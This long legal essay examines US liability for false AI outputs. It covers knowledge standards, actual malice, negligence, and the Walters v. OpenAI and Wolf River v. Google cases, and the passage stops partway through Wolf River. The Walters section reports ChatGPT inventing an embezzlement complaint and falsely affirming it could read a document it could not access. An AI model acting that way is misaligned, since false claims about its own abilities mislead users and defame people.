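# General and specific knowledge in liability for harmful AI outputs

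## Knowing that a system makes errors and knowing of one false statement

Language models, which are computer programs that compose text in reply to requests, sometimes produce false or harmful text. People who say this text injured them have sued the companies that run the models, mostly in the United States. The suits concern defamation (false statements that damage a reputation), copyright, and liability for the deaths of users or of people whom users attacked. In many of them, the parties dispute what the company knew. A developer knows that its model will produce false statements about somebody, and the question is whether this legally counts as knowing when the model produces a false statement about one particular person.

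General knowledge means knowing that a system produces some false or harmful outputs, but not which ones. Specific knowledge means knowing of a particular false claim, infringed work or dangerous user. Courts also recognise constructive knowledge, which they attribute to a party that had reason to find something out, whether or not it did.

### How a model produces a falsehood that nobody has read

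Before the public sees a libel in a newspaper, someone has written it and usually an editor has read it, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it. In training, the developer adjusts the model's numerical settings until it predicts the next word well in a very large body of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can yield different answers.

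The output goes to the user without any employee reading it first, though automated filters may screen it for some kinds of content. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2023, in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), that a company is therefore highly unlikely to know, when it designs the program, that the program will produce defamatory falsehoods about particular people.

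Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-source model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The outputs were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The paper's explanation compares generating a valid statement with sorting statements into valid and invalid, from a pile that is half valid examples and half random errors. Generating is in a sense the harder task, because a model that generated only valid statements could also sort them by assigning valid statements a high probability and errors a low one. The paper uses this to show that a model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus some corrections that are small when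 wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays fit those conditions. Each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, and no pattern in the training text lets a model work out the date for a person the text barely mentions. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthday facts after this first stage of training is at least 20%, even if the text contains no mistakes.

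Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many errors remain because most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces hallucination to several stages, including the moment of answering, and says that the effect of training models with human ratings is still debated.

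Developers know that errors are predictable in aggregate. Three of the four people who wrote the birthday paper worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. But errors are avoidable in principle, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make none. The number of false statements that reach users therefore depends partly on choices about training and testing, and a plaintiff can argue that those choices were careless.

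### Some outputs, a category of outputs, one output

A developer's knowledge can be divided into three levels, from general to specific. At the first level, the developer knows that some outputs are false or harmful. At the second, it knows that outputs of a certain category are especially likely to be false or harmful. At the third, it knows of a particular claim, copyrighted work or user.

Developers reach the lowest step by measuring errors. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a second language model with web access check the answers for factual errors. A company can learn its model's error rate this way without staff reading the individual answers. An older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 20.6% of GPT-4o responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% for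 the main GPT-5 model and 4.8% for the version that reasons at length before answering. These figures cover errors of every kind. The share that accuses a named person of something must be far smaller, but the chart does not give it.

Developers learn which categories of output are prone to error from research and from narrower tests. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that a model is more likely to fabricate information about a concept that is rarer in its training text. The same presumably applies to people, which would make fabrication more likely for a private individual than for a president. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update of its models, covers three sets of difficult prompts: one heavy with factual questions, one from conversations in which users had flagged an error, and one on medical, legal and financial matters. The company chose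 them because errors are likely there or matter most, and it warns that the error rates do not reflect ordinary use. A developer that runs such tests can hardly deny knowing that these categories carry a risk, but it has not thereby learned of any false statement about a particular patient or litigant.

The top step usually depends on outside information, such as a complaint, or on staff looking at one user's conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the gap between this step and the ones below it. OpenAI took conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and recorded whether the new model made any error at all, and separately whether it repeated the specific error the user had reported. The company therefore holds records of particular mistakes, but it is less clear that it knows of them, because it removed identifying details from the conversations and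 a user's flag is an allegation that someone still has to check.

### Degrees of fault, and what the fault is about

Lawyers use a second scale to rank how blameworthy the defendant was. Strict liability is at the bottom and does not depend on knowledge or carelessness, so the maker of a defective product may have to pay for an injury however careful it was. A negligent defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable risk, even if the defendant never thought about that risk. A reckless defendant was aware of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. A defendant acts knowingly if it is aware that a fact is true or is practically certain that a result will follow, and intentionally if it acts to bring about the result.

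A company's degree of fault is independent of how general or specific the matter is. A company can be certain of a general fact, such as that its model will defame someone this week, and merely careless about a specific one, such as a complaint that sat unread in an inbox. Saying "the company knew" states the degree of fault but not what the company knew, whereas each legal rule specifies both.

Libel, the branch of defamation law that covers written statements, uses most of the scale of fault by itself. As The Volokh Conspiracy sets out, a company is potentially liable if it knows that a statement is false and defamatory, or recklessly disregards the likelihood that it is. If the victim is a private figure and the matter is of public concern, negligence can be enough to recover for proven harm. On purely private matters strict liability is possible in principle, though almost every state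 demands negligence there too. The other fields pair fault and object differently:

| Type of claim | Level of fault | What the fault concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Libel of a public figure | Knowledge or recklessness, together called actual malice | The falsity of the statement in the lawsuit |
| Libel of a private person | Usually negligence | The risk of publishing a falsehood of that kind |
| Strict liability | None | Nothing beyond the harmful output and the damage |
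| Contributory copyright infringement (helping or encouraging someone else to infringe) | Knowledge, until *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026; since then knowledge alone is not enough | Infringement by others, with disagreement over how particular the knowledge had to be |
| Death or injury | Often negligence | A foreseeable danger to people in general, or one that a known user faces or poses |

The problem of purely statistical knowledge arose in American injury law long before chatbots. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, a person can count as intending a harm they know is substantially certain to follow, even without wanting it. Read literally, this test would treat a railway company as intending every accident it can predict from past years. The *Restatement*'s commentary therefore suggests confining the test to defendants who know that they will harm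 a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. The users of a national chatbot, and the people they ask about, are numerous and spread across the country.

### A thousand accusations a week

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model gives 10 million answers about named people each week, and 1 answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation. The expected number of false accusations is 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1,000 a week. If the errors occur independently, the actual count will nearly always lie between 900 and 1,100, and the chance of a week with none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. The company can therefore be virtually certain that some people will be falsely accused.

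Any one of those answers has a 99.99% chance of containing no false accusation. An employee who knew only the overall rate and had to guess whether a particular answer contained a false accusation would guess that it didn't.

Knowing that errors are concentrated in one category narrows the gap between general and specific knowledge but doesn't close it. Suppose 100,000 of the week's answers concern the criminal records of little-known people, and these answers contain 500 false accusations, half of the week's total. The rate in that category is 1 in 200, fifty times the overall rate, but any given answer is still 99.5% likely to contain no false accusation. A complaint changes the odds much more. If a woman reports that the model's answers describe her as an embezzler, and staff enter her name ten times, see the accusation six times and find no such case in the court records, they know of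 a particular false claim and have good reason to expect it again.

A plaintiff will stress the 1,000 false accusations a week, and the company will stress the 99.99%. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the legal rule. For negligence, the weekly total matters a great deal. If a cheap filter would stop half of the accusations, leaving it out harms the reputations of 500 people a week, and the fact that nobody could have listed those people in advance does not excuse the company. Where the plaintiff must prove that the company knew a particular statement was probably false, the odds for that statement matter, and the overall rate suggests it was probably not false.

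Looking only at the single answer has an uncomfortable result. If the service grows tenfold, the expected number of false accusations rises to 10,000 a week, but the company's knowledge, measured this way, does not increase, because the odds for each answer stay the same. Looking only at the total is also awkward. A large newspaper knows that some of the thousands of stories it prints in a year will be wrong, and on that reasoning it would have published each of those errors knowingly. A small paper with a far worse record might escape that conclusion because it prints fewer stories.

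### What a ruling decides at each stage

Several rulings on AI companies' knowledge look contradictory because judges made them at different stages of a lawsuit. In an American civil suit, the plaintiff alleges facts in a complaint, and the defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the start. On that motion, the court assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a valid claim. A plaintiff who alleges, with enough supporting detail, that a company knew its chatbot was spreading a falsehood may therefore get past this stage without proving what the company knew.

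If the case survives, the parties enter discovery, in which they demand documents from each other, such as internal error reports and complaint logs, and question witnesses, such as engineers, under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. A January 2025 brief in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, states the usual test, which is that there must be no genuine issue of material fact and the party asking must be entitled to win as a matter of law. At this point the plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations and needs evidence from which a jury could find the required fault. If there is a real conflict in that evidence, the case goes to trial.

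The Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's libel suit, in January 2024, but granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, after discovery, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The 2024 ruling, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, is a single paragraph without reasons, so it is weak evidence of what the court thought about knowledge.

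States also differ in how much a complaint must contain. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to end a Delaware defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion of the suit, describes Delaware's requirements for a complaint as unusually permissive. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish that Google knew anything. Nor does it conflict with a Georgia judge's finding, on a full record, that another plaintiff had failed to prove his case.

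## Public figures: a known error rate and the actual malice standard

The rule that makes it hard for public figures to win libel suits comes from *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). In 1960 the newspaper printed an advertisement that sought money for the civil rights movement and described a "wave of terror" in the South. The advertisement contained some errors, and L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, won a libel verdict against the newspaper. The US Supreme Court reversed the verdict, holding that a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about his official conduct without proving actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to public figures who hold no office.

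### What the defendant actually believed

The Court explained reckless disregard four years later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read on television the answers of a union member, J. D. Albin, who falsely said that money had passed from the union's president to a deputy sheriff named Thompson. Louisiana's highest court found St. Amant reckless because he knew nothing of Thompson's activities himself, relied on Albin alone, did not check with people at the union office, and gave no thought to whether the words were defamatory.

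The US Supreme Court disagreed, because none of this showed that St. Amant doubted what Albin had sworn to. A plaintiff needs evidence that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication". The Court also repeated an earlier wording of the standard, a high degree of awareness of probable falsity.

The test is therefore subjective. It concerns what the defendant believed, not what a reasonable publisher would have believed or found out by checking, so constructive knowledge is not enough. The Court conceded that this might put "a premium on ignorance", since a publisher who never inquires may never come to doubt anything. It accepted that risk because it thought a rule of ordinary care would lead people to censor themselves when discussing public officials. Justice Fortas dissented and would have required St. Amant to make a good-faith check first.

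Defendants cannot avoid liability just by testifying that they believed the story. A jury may disbelieve them if, for instance, they made the story up or had obvious reasons to doubt their informant.

Both of the Court's formulas refer to the statement the plaintiff is suing over. General information in the company's possession does not count unless it made the responsible people doubt that statement. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), which a New York University law clinic filed in *Walters v. OpenAI* in support of neither side, gives *Sullivan* as an example. Sullivan could not prove malice by pointing to earlier stories in the *Times*, because the employees who approved the advertisement did not know of them.

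Courts assess actual malice as of the moment of publication. No employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so only doubts that someone at the company already had can count against the company.

### The embezzlement that ChatGPT invented

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. The false accusation against him reached one reader, Frederick Riehl, a friend of more than a decade who edited the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com. Riehl also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF). On 3 May 2023, SAF sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigations of the group. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint and asked ChatGPT for a summary.

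OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out Riehl's prompts in order. He first pasted in sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, pasted in only the complaint's web address, and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. He was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no internet connection and limited information about events after 2021. It responded that it could not read or retrieve documents.

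Riehl entered the address again with no other text. This time ChatGPT produced an apology and a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF. The address contained "saf.org" and "Complaint" but nothing about Ferguson or the real claims, so the model had little information about the case. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the document. The answer was yes, and the new summary named Mark Walters as the defendant.

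Riehl asked for more, and ChatGPT eventually produced the full text of a complaint against Walters by SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, with a case number. There was no such lawsuit, and Walters had never been SAF's treasurer or finance chief. Riehl searched for news of the accusation, found none, and learned that the case number belonged to an unrelated case. Gottlieb then told him by phone that the story was made up. All this took about an hour and a half. When Riehl challenged the output, ChatGPT called the document "a genuine legal complaint".

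Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each re-entered his prompts word for word, and neither attempt reproduced it.

OpenAI had warned Riehl several times that ChatGPT made mistakes. A notice under the text box read that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use, which he had accepted twice, advised users to check the output. He had also seen ChatGPT give what he called "flat-out fictional" responses. One reply in the conversation gave the model's cutoff date as September 2021, long before SAF filed its suit.

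Walters sued in June 2023. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient on its own: the output was not defamatory, Walters could not show the required fault, and he had no damages to recover.

### Whether anyone believed it, and what the warnings did

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the plaintiff. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output that way. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the order, lists the reasons: OpenAI's disclaimers, the replies about internet access and the cutoff date, and Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false.

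The evidence about what Riehl believed was mixed. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters's lawyer, Monroe (2025), quoted Riehl's testimony that the statements were "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also said he did not know the statements were false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Riehl had at most suspected, for a time, that ChatGPT was using non-public files to describe another lawsuit, and that no reasonable user would have read the output that way.

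Cason's wording is compatible with Walters's point. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her as writing that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But a reader who tries to verify an accusation has usually understood it as a claim of fact, and may think less of the accused in the meantime.

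If general warnings made any output non-defamatory, nobody could win a libel suit against a chatbot company that posted them. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed this out in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (2025), before the ruling. Goldman, a law professor, wrote afterwards that if such disclaimers suffice, "this litigation genre is moot".

Older cases give reasons to doubt that disclaimers are enough to avoid liability. Musser and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court has refused to let writers who accuse someone of a crime escape liability by adding "I think". In a 1999 Georgia case, *Harcrow v. Struhar*, the defendant had said that he was not calling the plaintiffs responsible for an atrocious act, but the court held that this did not cancel the plain meaning of the accusation. Monroe relied on another Georgia decision, *Smith v.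 Stewart*, under which even the label "fiction" does not protect a passage that readers could reasonably take as fact.

Eugene Volokh likewise argues, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, that warnings about errors do not protect AI companies from liability. They cannot work as a contractual waiver, since the person defamed has usually not agreed to anything. Volokh also compares them to a front-page notice that a newspaper may sometimes publish inaccurate information, which would not protect the paper if it called a named man a child molester.

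OpenAI cited decisions in which cautious language had defeated a claim. Monroe replied that the speakers in those cases had hedged the particular statement, for example by presenting it as an opinion or a prediction. ChatGPT's output about Walters contained no such hedge, and even included a statement that the model could read the document after all.

Cason did not have to decide whether a disclaimer under a text box is enough by itself. Riehl was a board member of the organisation in question, he had the real complaint, and the conversation contained specific signs that the model could not have read it. A stranger who asks about a prospective business partner has none of these advantages. A year after the decision, Inforrm, a media law blog, called it an open question whether courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight as AI becomes more accurate and more trusted. If they do not,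 greater accuracy would hurt the company on this point, because readers would have better reason to believe a false answer. But it would help the company on actual malice, because any one answer would be less likely to be false.

Cason also ruled against Walters on damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. Courts normally presume some damage when a defendant falsely accuses someone of a crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. Georgia law also bars punitive damages for plaintiffs who never asked for a correction, and Walters had not asked. Monroe argued that a request would have been pointless because Riehl, the only reader, already knew the truth.

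### How the court reached its ruling on malice

Walters had to prove actual malice only if he was a public figure. Monroe, his lawyer, conceded that Walters was well known among gun-rights supporters but argued that this was irrelevant to the accusation. A limited-purpose public figure has that status only within an existing public controversy, and there was no controversy about embezzlement at SAF before ChatGPT's output. Monroe said that a defendant could not invent a scandal and then use it to make the plaintiff a public figure.

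OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the advocacy of gun-rights organisations, and argued that an accusation of stealing from such an organisation would affect Walters's credibility as an advocate. The court agreed that he was at least a limited-purpose public figure, citing his prominence as a commentator and his radio audience, which he put at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. The choice between these definitions will matter in other cases, because nobody will have been discussing a hallucinated scandal before it appears in an AI's output.

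Walters then needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or probably false. He began with OpenAI's own admissions. OpenAI knew, and told users, that ChatGPT fabricated facts, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Yet OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public as a research tool and had no way to monitor the falsehoods. Monroe concluded that leaving such a system running was reckless disregard.

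OpenAI replied that nobody at the company had written or reviewed the output, or known of it before Walters sued. It also argued that he had to name the individual employees who acted with malice, and it added in a footnote that a plaintiff was highly unlikely ever to prove malice for "a computer output". Monroe thought this amounted to a licence to publish anything, provided a machine wrote it. Musser and colleagues also rejected the requirement to name an employee who had written, reviewed or known of the output. They said OpenAI had based this requirement on passing remarks in cases where courts assumed a human speaker. In their view, employees who decide how a model is designed or monitored can be effectively responsible for what it later produces, even if they never see it.

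Cason ruled for OpenAI. In passages quoted by AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), she found no evidence that anyone at the company "had any way of knowing" that the output Riehl received "would probably be false", and held that only such evidence, about "the specific challenged output itself", could prove malice. Altman's remark and the warnings showed that OpenAI expected errors, but not what anyone believed about a lawsuit against Mark Walters.

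The court also relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which the company's expert had called industry-leading in testimony that Walters did not rebut. Because the court had already found no evidence of ordinary negligence, it held that Walters could not meet the more demanding actual malice standard either.

The evidence of effort is weaker support for the absence of actual malice than the finding about the particular output. Goldman reads the order as implying that taking steps against hallucination always rules out actual malice, which would go further than *St. Amant*. A newspaper with excellent fact-checkers still acts with actual malice if its editor prints a story he believes is probably false. Good general practice may make such a belief less likely, but it cannot show that nobody held it.

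### Which error rate matters

In the earlier hypothetical, 1 answer in 10,000 about named people contains a false accusation, or about 1,000 answers a week. A person who knew only that rate would have no serious doubts about the next answer, so Cason's reasoning is plainly right under *St. Amant* on these numbers.

The plaintiff, however, is suing over an accusation, not an average answer. Suppose that 10,000 of the week's answers accuse the named person of something and that 9,000 of the accusations are true, because most of them concern people with real convictions. The other 1,000 are false, so an accusation has a 10% chance of being false, a thousand times the overall rate. A careful editor might well have serious doubts about printing a criminal charge on those odds, although it would probably still be true. The Supreme Court said in *St. Amant* that no single definition could capture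 reckless disregard, and it did not attach a percentage to "serious doubts".

The error rate can be far higher in a narrower category. Suppose 2,000 users ask a model to summarize a lawsuit at a web address it cannot open, and it produces a summary each time, but 1,900 of the summaries are wrong. An engineer who knew this would believe that any particular summary was probably false, even without reading it. Real error rates have exceeded 50% for some tasks. Musser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by William H. Walters (not the plaintiff) and Esther Isabelle Wilder, who found that 55% of the citations they obtained from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18% for GPT-4.

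Riehl's request fell into a category of this kind, as OpenAI's own defence shows. The company argued that no reasonable user could have believed the summary, because the model had no internet access and its training data ended before SAF sued. Anyone at OpenAI who considered those facts would also have realised that such a summary would probably be false. If the facts were obvious enough to put Riehl on his guard, it is hard to say that nobody at OpenAI could have known this.

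Yet the subjective test protects the company. OpenAI's employees did not know that Riehl had asked, and Walters offered no evidence that any of them had thought about what the model did with links it could not open. Under *St. Amant*, it is irrelevant what they would have concluded if they had. A plaintiff would have a much better case than Walters did with internal test results showing that the company had measured such a category, found most of its answers false and released the model unchanged. No court has to treat a whole category as equivalent to a statement, but the company's belief about the category would then imply a belief about each statement in it.

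### The neighbourhood gossip

Monroe compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" and then repeats a damaging story. On this comparison, the disclaimers count against the company because, if they were serious warnings, they showed that OpenAI doubted its own output.

Admitting doubt is good evidence of recklessness in a human gossip, who has a particular story in mind. OpenAI's warning appears under every answer, including the correct ones, so readers can't use it to identify the doubtful ones. The company took the warnings as evidence of care and argued that they ruled out any inference of recklessness. That also goes too far, because a publisher who knows that a particular story is false has actual malice even if it prints the story under a warning. The warning shows only that the publisher considers errors possible, not that it believes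 this particular story is probably false.

*St. Amant* lets plaintiffs make a better comparison, between ChatGPT and an unreliable informant. St. Amant escaped liability partly because the plaintiff, Thompson, had no evidence that the informant, Albin, was known for lying or had misled St. Amant before. OpenAI had long known that ChatGPT fabricated information. Whether that gives it "obvious reasons to doubt" an answer depends on how often answers of that sort are wrong. An informant who errs once in 10,000 stories is more reliable than most newspaper sources, but nobody could sincerely trust the next citation from one who invents more than half of them.

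### The objection that this is strict liability

When Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to hallucinate, Cason answered that this would impose strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for any mistaken output however much care it took. The same objection is stronger for actual malice. If knowing that some errors will occur amounted to malice, public figures could recover for a newspaper's honest mistakes, and *Sullivan* would not protect anyone who knew they sometimes made mistakes. A chatbot company could avoid liability only by refusing to answer questions about public figures. Musser and colleagues stress that such refusals would also harm users, who have their own constitutional interest in receiving information.

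The objection defeats a rule that treats any known error rate above zero as reckless. It is weaker against a rule that applies only when a company knows that most of its model's answers in some category are false. Such a company could avoid liability by blocking that category or correcting the model, and could still answer everything else. Liability would still depend on what the company believed, so the rule would not impose liability without fault.

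Musser and colleagues similarly propose inferring malice where a developer consciously disregards a substantial risk of false statements about particular public figures. Their example is a developer who deliberately trains a model on 4chan, an internet forum, knowing that it is full of damaging falsehoods about Hillary Clinton and other politicians. The developer has good reason to expect false answers about identifiable people, even before the model produces them. In Walters's case, they urged the court to ask whether OpenAI knew of a "particularized risk" to his reputation, but there was no sign that it did.

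In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively argues that an AI company may satisfy the actual malice standard if it "has received actual notice of particular spurious information" from its software and refuses to act. The company could keep a list of assertions that it knows to be false and check each output against it. Volokh's view in The Volokh Conspiracy is that if the company did not do so fairly promptly, and the program kept producing an assertion the company knew was false, the company would be acting with knowledge or recklessness. This argument does not make general awareness of errors reckless, because it relies on a complaint to make the company aware that a particular claim is false.

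Walters could not use this argument because he never told OpenAI about the falsehood before he sued. His lawyer pointed out that the company refused to say whether it had since done anything to stop ChatGPT from repeating it. But what OpenAI did after he sued could not show what anyone there believed on 3 May, and Walters knew of no later repetition.

Critics and supporters of the ruling also disagree about incentives. In January 2025 Calvert worried that letting companies escape liability would give them no reason to reduce falsehoods. In June, after the decision, AEI was more favourable, arguing that it rewards companies for warning users and investing in accuracy, and encourages journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. That reward for companies comes mainly from the court's treatment of negligence and defamatory meaning. The actual malice rule alone gives a company little reason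 to measure its errors, since detailed results might provide the evidence that Walters lacked.

### How much the ruling settles

The Superior Court of Gwinnett County is a trial court, so its decision binds Walters and OpenAI but not other judges, who may follow it if they find the reasoning persuasive. The Delaware court hearing Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, for example, is free to disagree. After the ruling, Walters's lawyer said only that they were "considering our options", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

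The facts further reduce the ruling's persuasive weight. Walters would have lost even if Cason had accepted his whole argument about malice, because the judgment also rested on the lack of defamatory meaning and damages. He did not answer OpenAI's expert, admitted he had suffered no harm, and sued over an accusation that its only reader had checked and rejected the same day. Goldman called the case so weak that it offers only limited insight into when the makers of AI models might be liable.

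## Private plaintiffs: general risk and the negligence standard

Most people whom a chatbot might falsely accuse are not public figures. The US Supreme Court set the rule for them in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), which the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co* (1985) recounts. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer representing the family of a murdered 17-year-old in a suit against the policeman responsible. The magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called Gertz a "Leninist" and accused him of helping to frame the policeman. The Court held that Gertz was a private person, although he was a prominent lawyer and author. It also held that states may let private persons recover without proving actual malice, and may choose their own standard of fault as long as they require some fault.

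The Court reasoned that private persons have not invited public comment and usually lack the media access needed to answer a falsehood. Such access would help even less against a chatbot, because the victim can't tell which users received the false answer. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover compensation for actual injury, but the Court required proof of actual malice for punitive damages or for damages that the law presumes without proof of injury.

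### From a false statement to a missing precaution

Most states chose negligence as the standard for private plaintiffs. In Minnesota, a private person can recover if the defendant knew that the statement was false or would have known it by taking reasonable care. This test still concerns a specific statement, but the defendant need not have thought about it. The court considers what checks a reasonable publisher would have made and whether those checks would have revealed the error.

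A newspaper might be negligent because it didn't call the courthouse before printing a story. A chatbot company has no chance to make such a check before each answer, so it has to set up its checks in advance, through the model's training, the product's design or an automated filter. A court deciding whether the company took enough care therefore has to assess its precautions against a whole class of errors.

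General knowledge of a risk is relevant to whether a developer was negligent. Nobody has to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would foresee, but a developer that measures and publishes its model's error rate can hardly call false answers unforeseeable. Foreseeability alone does not prove negligence. A bus company knows that its buses will injure someone sooner or later, but it is negligent only if it fails to take reasonable care, for example by neglecting the brakes.

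Ignorance protects a company less under the negligence standard than under the actual malice rule, because a private plaintiff can argue that a reasonable developer would have tested what its model produces about named people.

### Weighing the cost of a filter

A common test for whether a precaution was required comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Under this test, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L. When a precaution would prevent only some of the accidents, its burden should be compared only with the expected loss it would prevent.

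Suppose the hypothetical chatbot's 1,000 false accusations a week cause an average loss of $2,000 each. The company could prevent 40% of them with a filter that costs $300,000 a week.

- Total expected loss: 1,000 × $2,000 = $2,000,000 a week
- Loss the filter would prevent: 400 × $2,000 = $800,000 a week
- Cost of the filter: $300,000 a week

Leaving out the filter saves the company $300,000 and costs other people $800,000, so it is negligent under Hand's test. It would still be negligent unless the filter prevented fewer than 150 accusations a week or the average loss was below $750.

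With the filter running, 600 false accusations a week remain. Suppose a second filter would also cost $300,000 but catch only a tenth of these. It would prevent 60 accusations and $120,000 in losses, so the company would not be negligent if it didn't install it, even though it would know that about 600 people a week will still be falsely accused. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for their losses.

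If the service grows tenfold, the first filter prevents $8 million in losses a week, but its cost may rise less than tenfold because the company has already paid to develop it. The negligence standard can therefore require a large service to take a precaution that would be too expensive for a small one with the same error rate.

The formula leaves out the true statements that filters also block. If this filter checks 9,000 true accusations a week and blocks a tenth of them, users lose 900 correct answers. The filter is still worth having unless those answers are worth more than about $556 each, but nobody has a good way of estimating their value. The average loss from a false accusation is just as hard to estimate. An average of $2,000 could mean that 999 accusations did no harm while one cost a business $2 million. Some harm to reputation also has no market price.

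The formula doesn't settle causation either. A plaintiff normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If her only evidence is that the filter stops 40% of false accusations, it probably would not have stopped the one about her, and she loses even though the company was negligent. Her case would be stronger if she ran the actual output through the filter and showed that it was blocked. She doesn't have to prove that the company knew of the particular output, but she may need evidence about that output to show that the company's negligence caused her injury.

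### Why Walters could not show negligence

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over an invented embezzlement claim, and Judge Cason held that he had not even shown negligence. She compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher in its position. According to the passages on Eric Goldman's blog, Walters had no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them.

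Cason rejected his argument that releasing ChatGPT was itself negligent because she thought it amounted to strict liability. She added that no case he cited treats a publisher as negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake".

The court cites OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users when it discusses actual malice, but they are at least as relevant to negligence. Goldman reads the court as crediting OpenAI, on the negligence question, for following industry practice.

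Cason was right to reject the argument Walters made. In terms of the Hand comparison, he had proved that there would be errors but had not identified a filter. Her ruling leaves open what happens when a plaintiff does identify one, and his own case suggested a possible filter. When Riehl first entered the link to the real complaint, ChatGPT responded that it could not retrieve documents. The model could evidently refuse, and an expert for Walters could have testified about what it would have cost to make it refuse consistently.

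### The lawsuit that Minnesota's attorney general never filed

Wolf River Electric, a private plaintiff with better evidence of harm, is suing Google in Minnesota. The company sells and installs solar panels, and became the state's largest solar contractor, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

The case concerns AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google displays with search results. On or around 2 September 2024, employees found an overview stating that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. It accused the company of misleading customers about savings, pressuring them and tricking them into contracts with hidden fees. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River, according to the complaint served with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025).

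The overview cited four sources: a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees in solar sales, a customer review on Angie's List, an announcement by the attorney general, and a local news story about that announcement. The attorney general had sued some solar companies in April 2022, but neither the announcement, which named ten parties, nor the news story mentioned Wolf River. The complaint alleges more narrowly that the *Star Tribune* article and the review did not report any lawsuit against the company.

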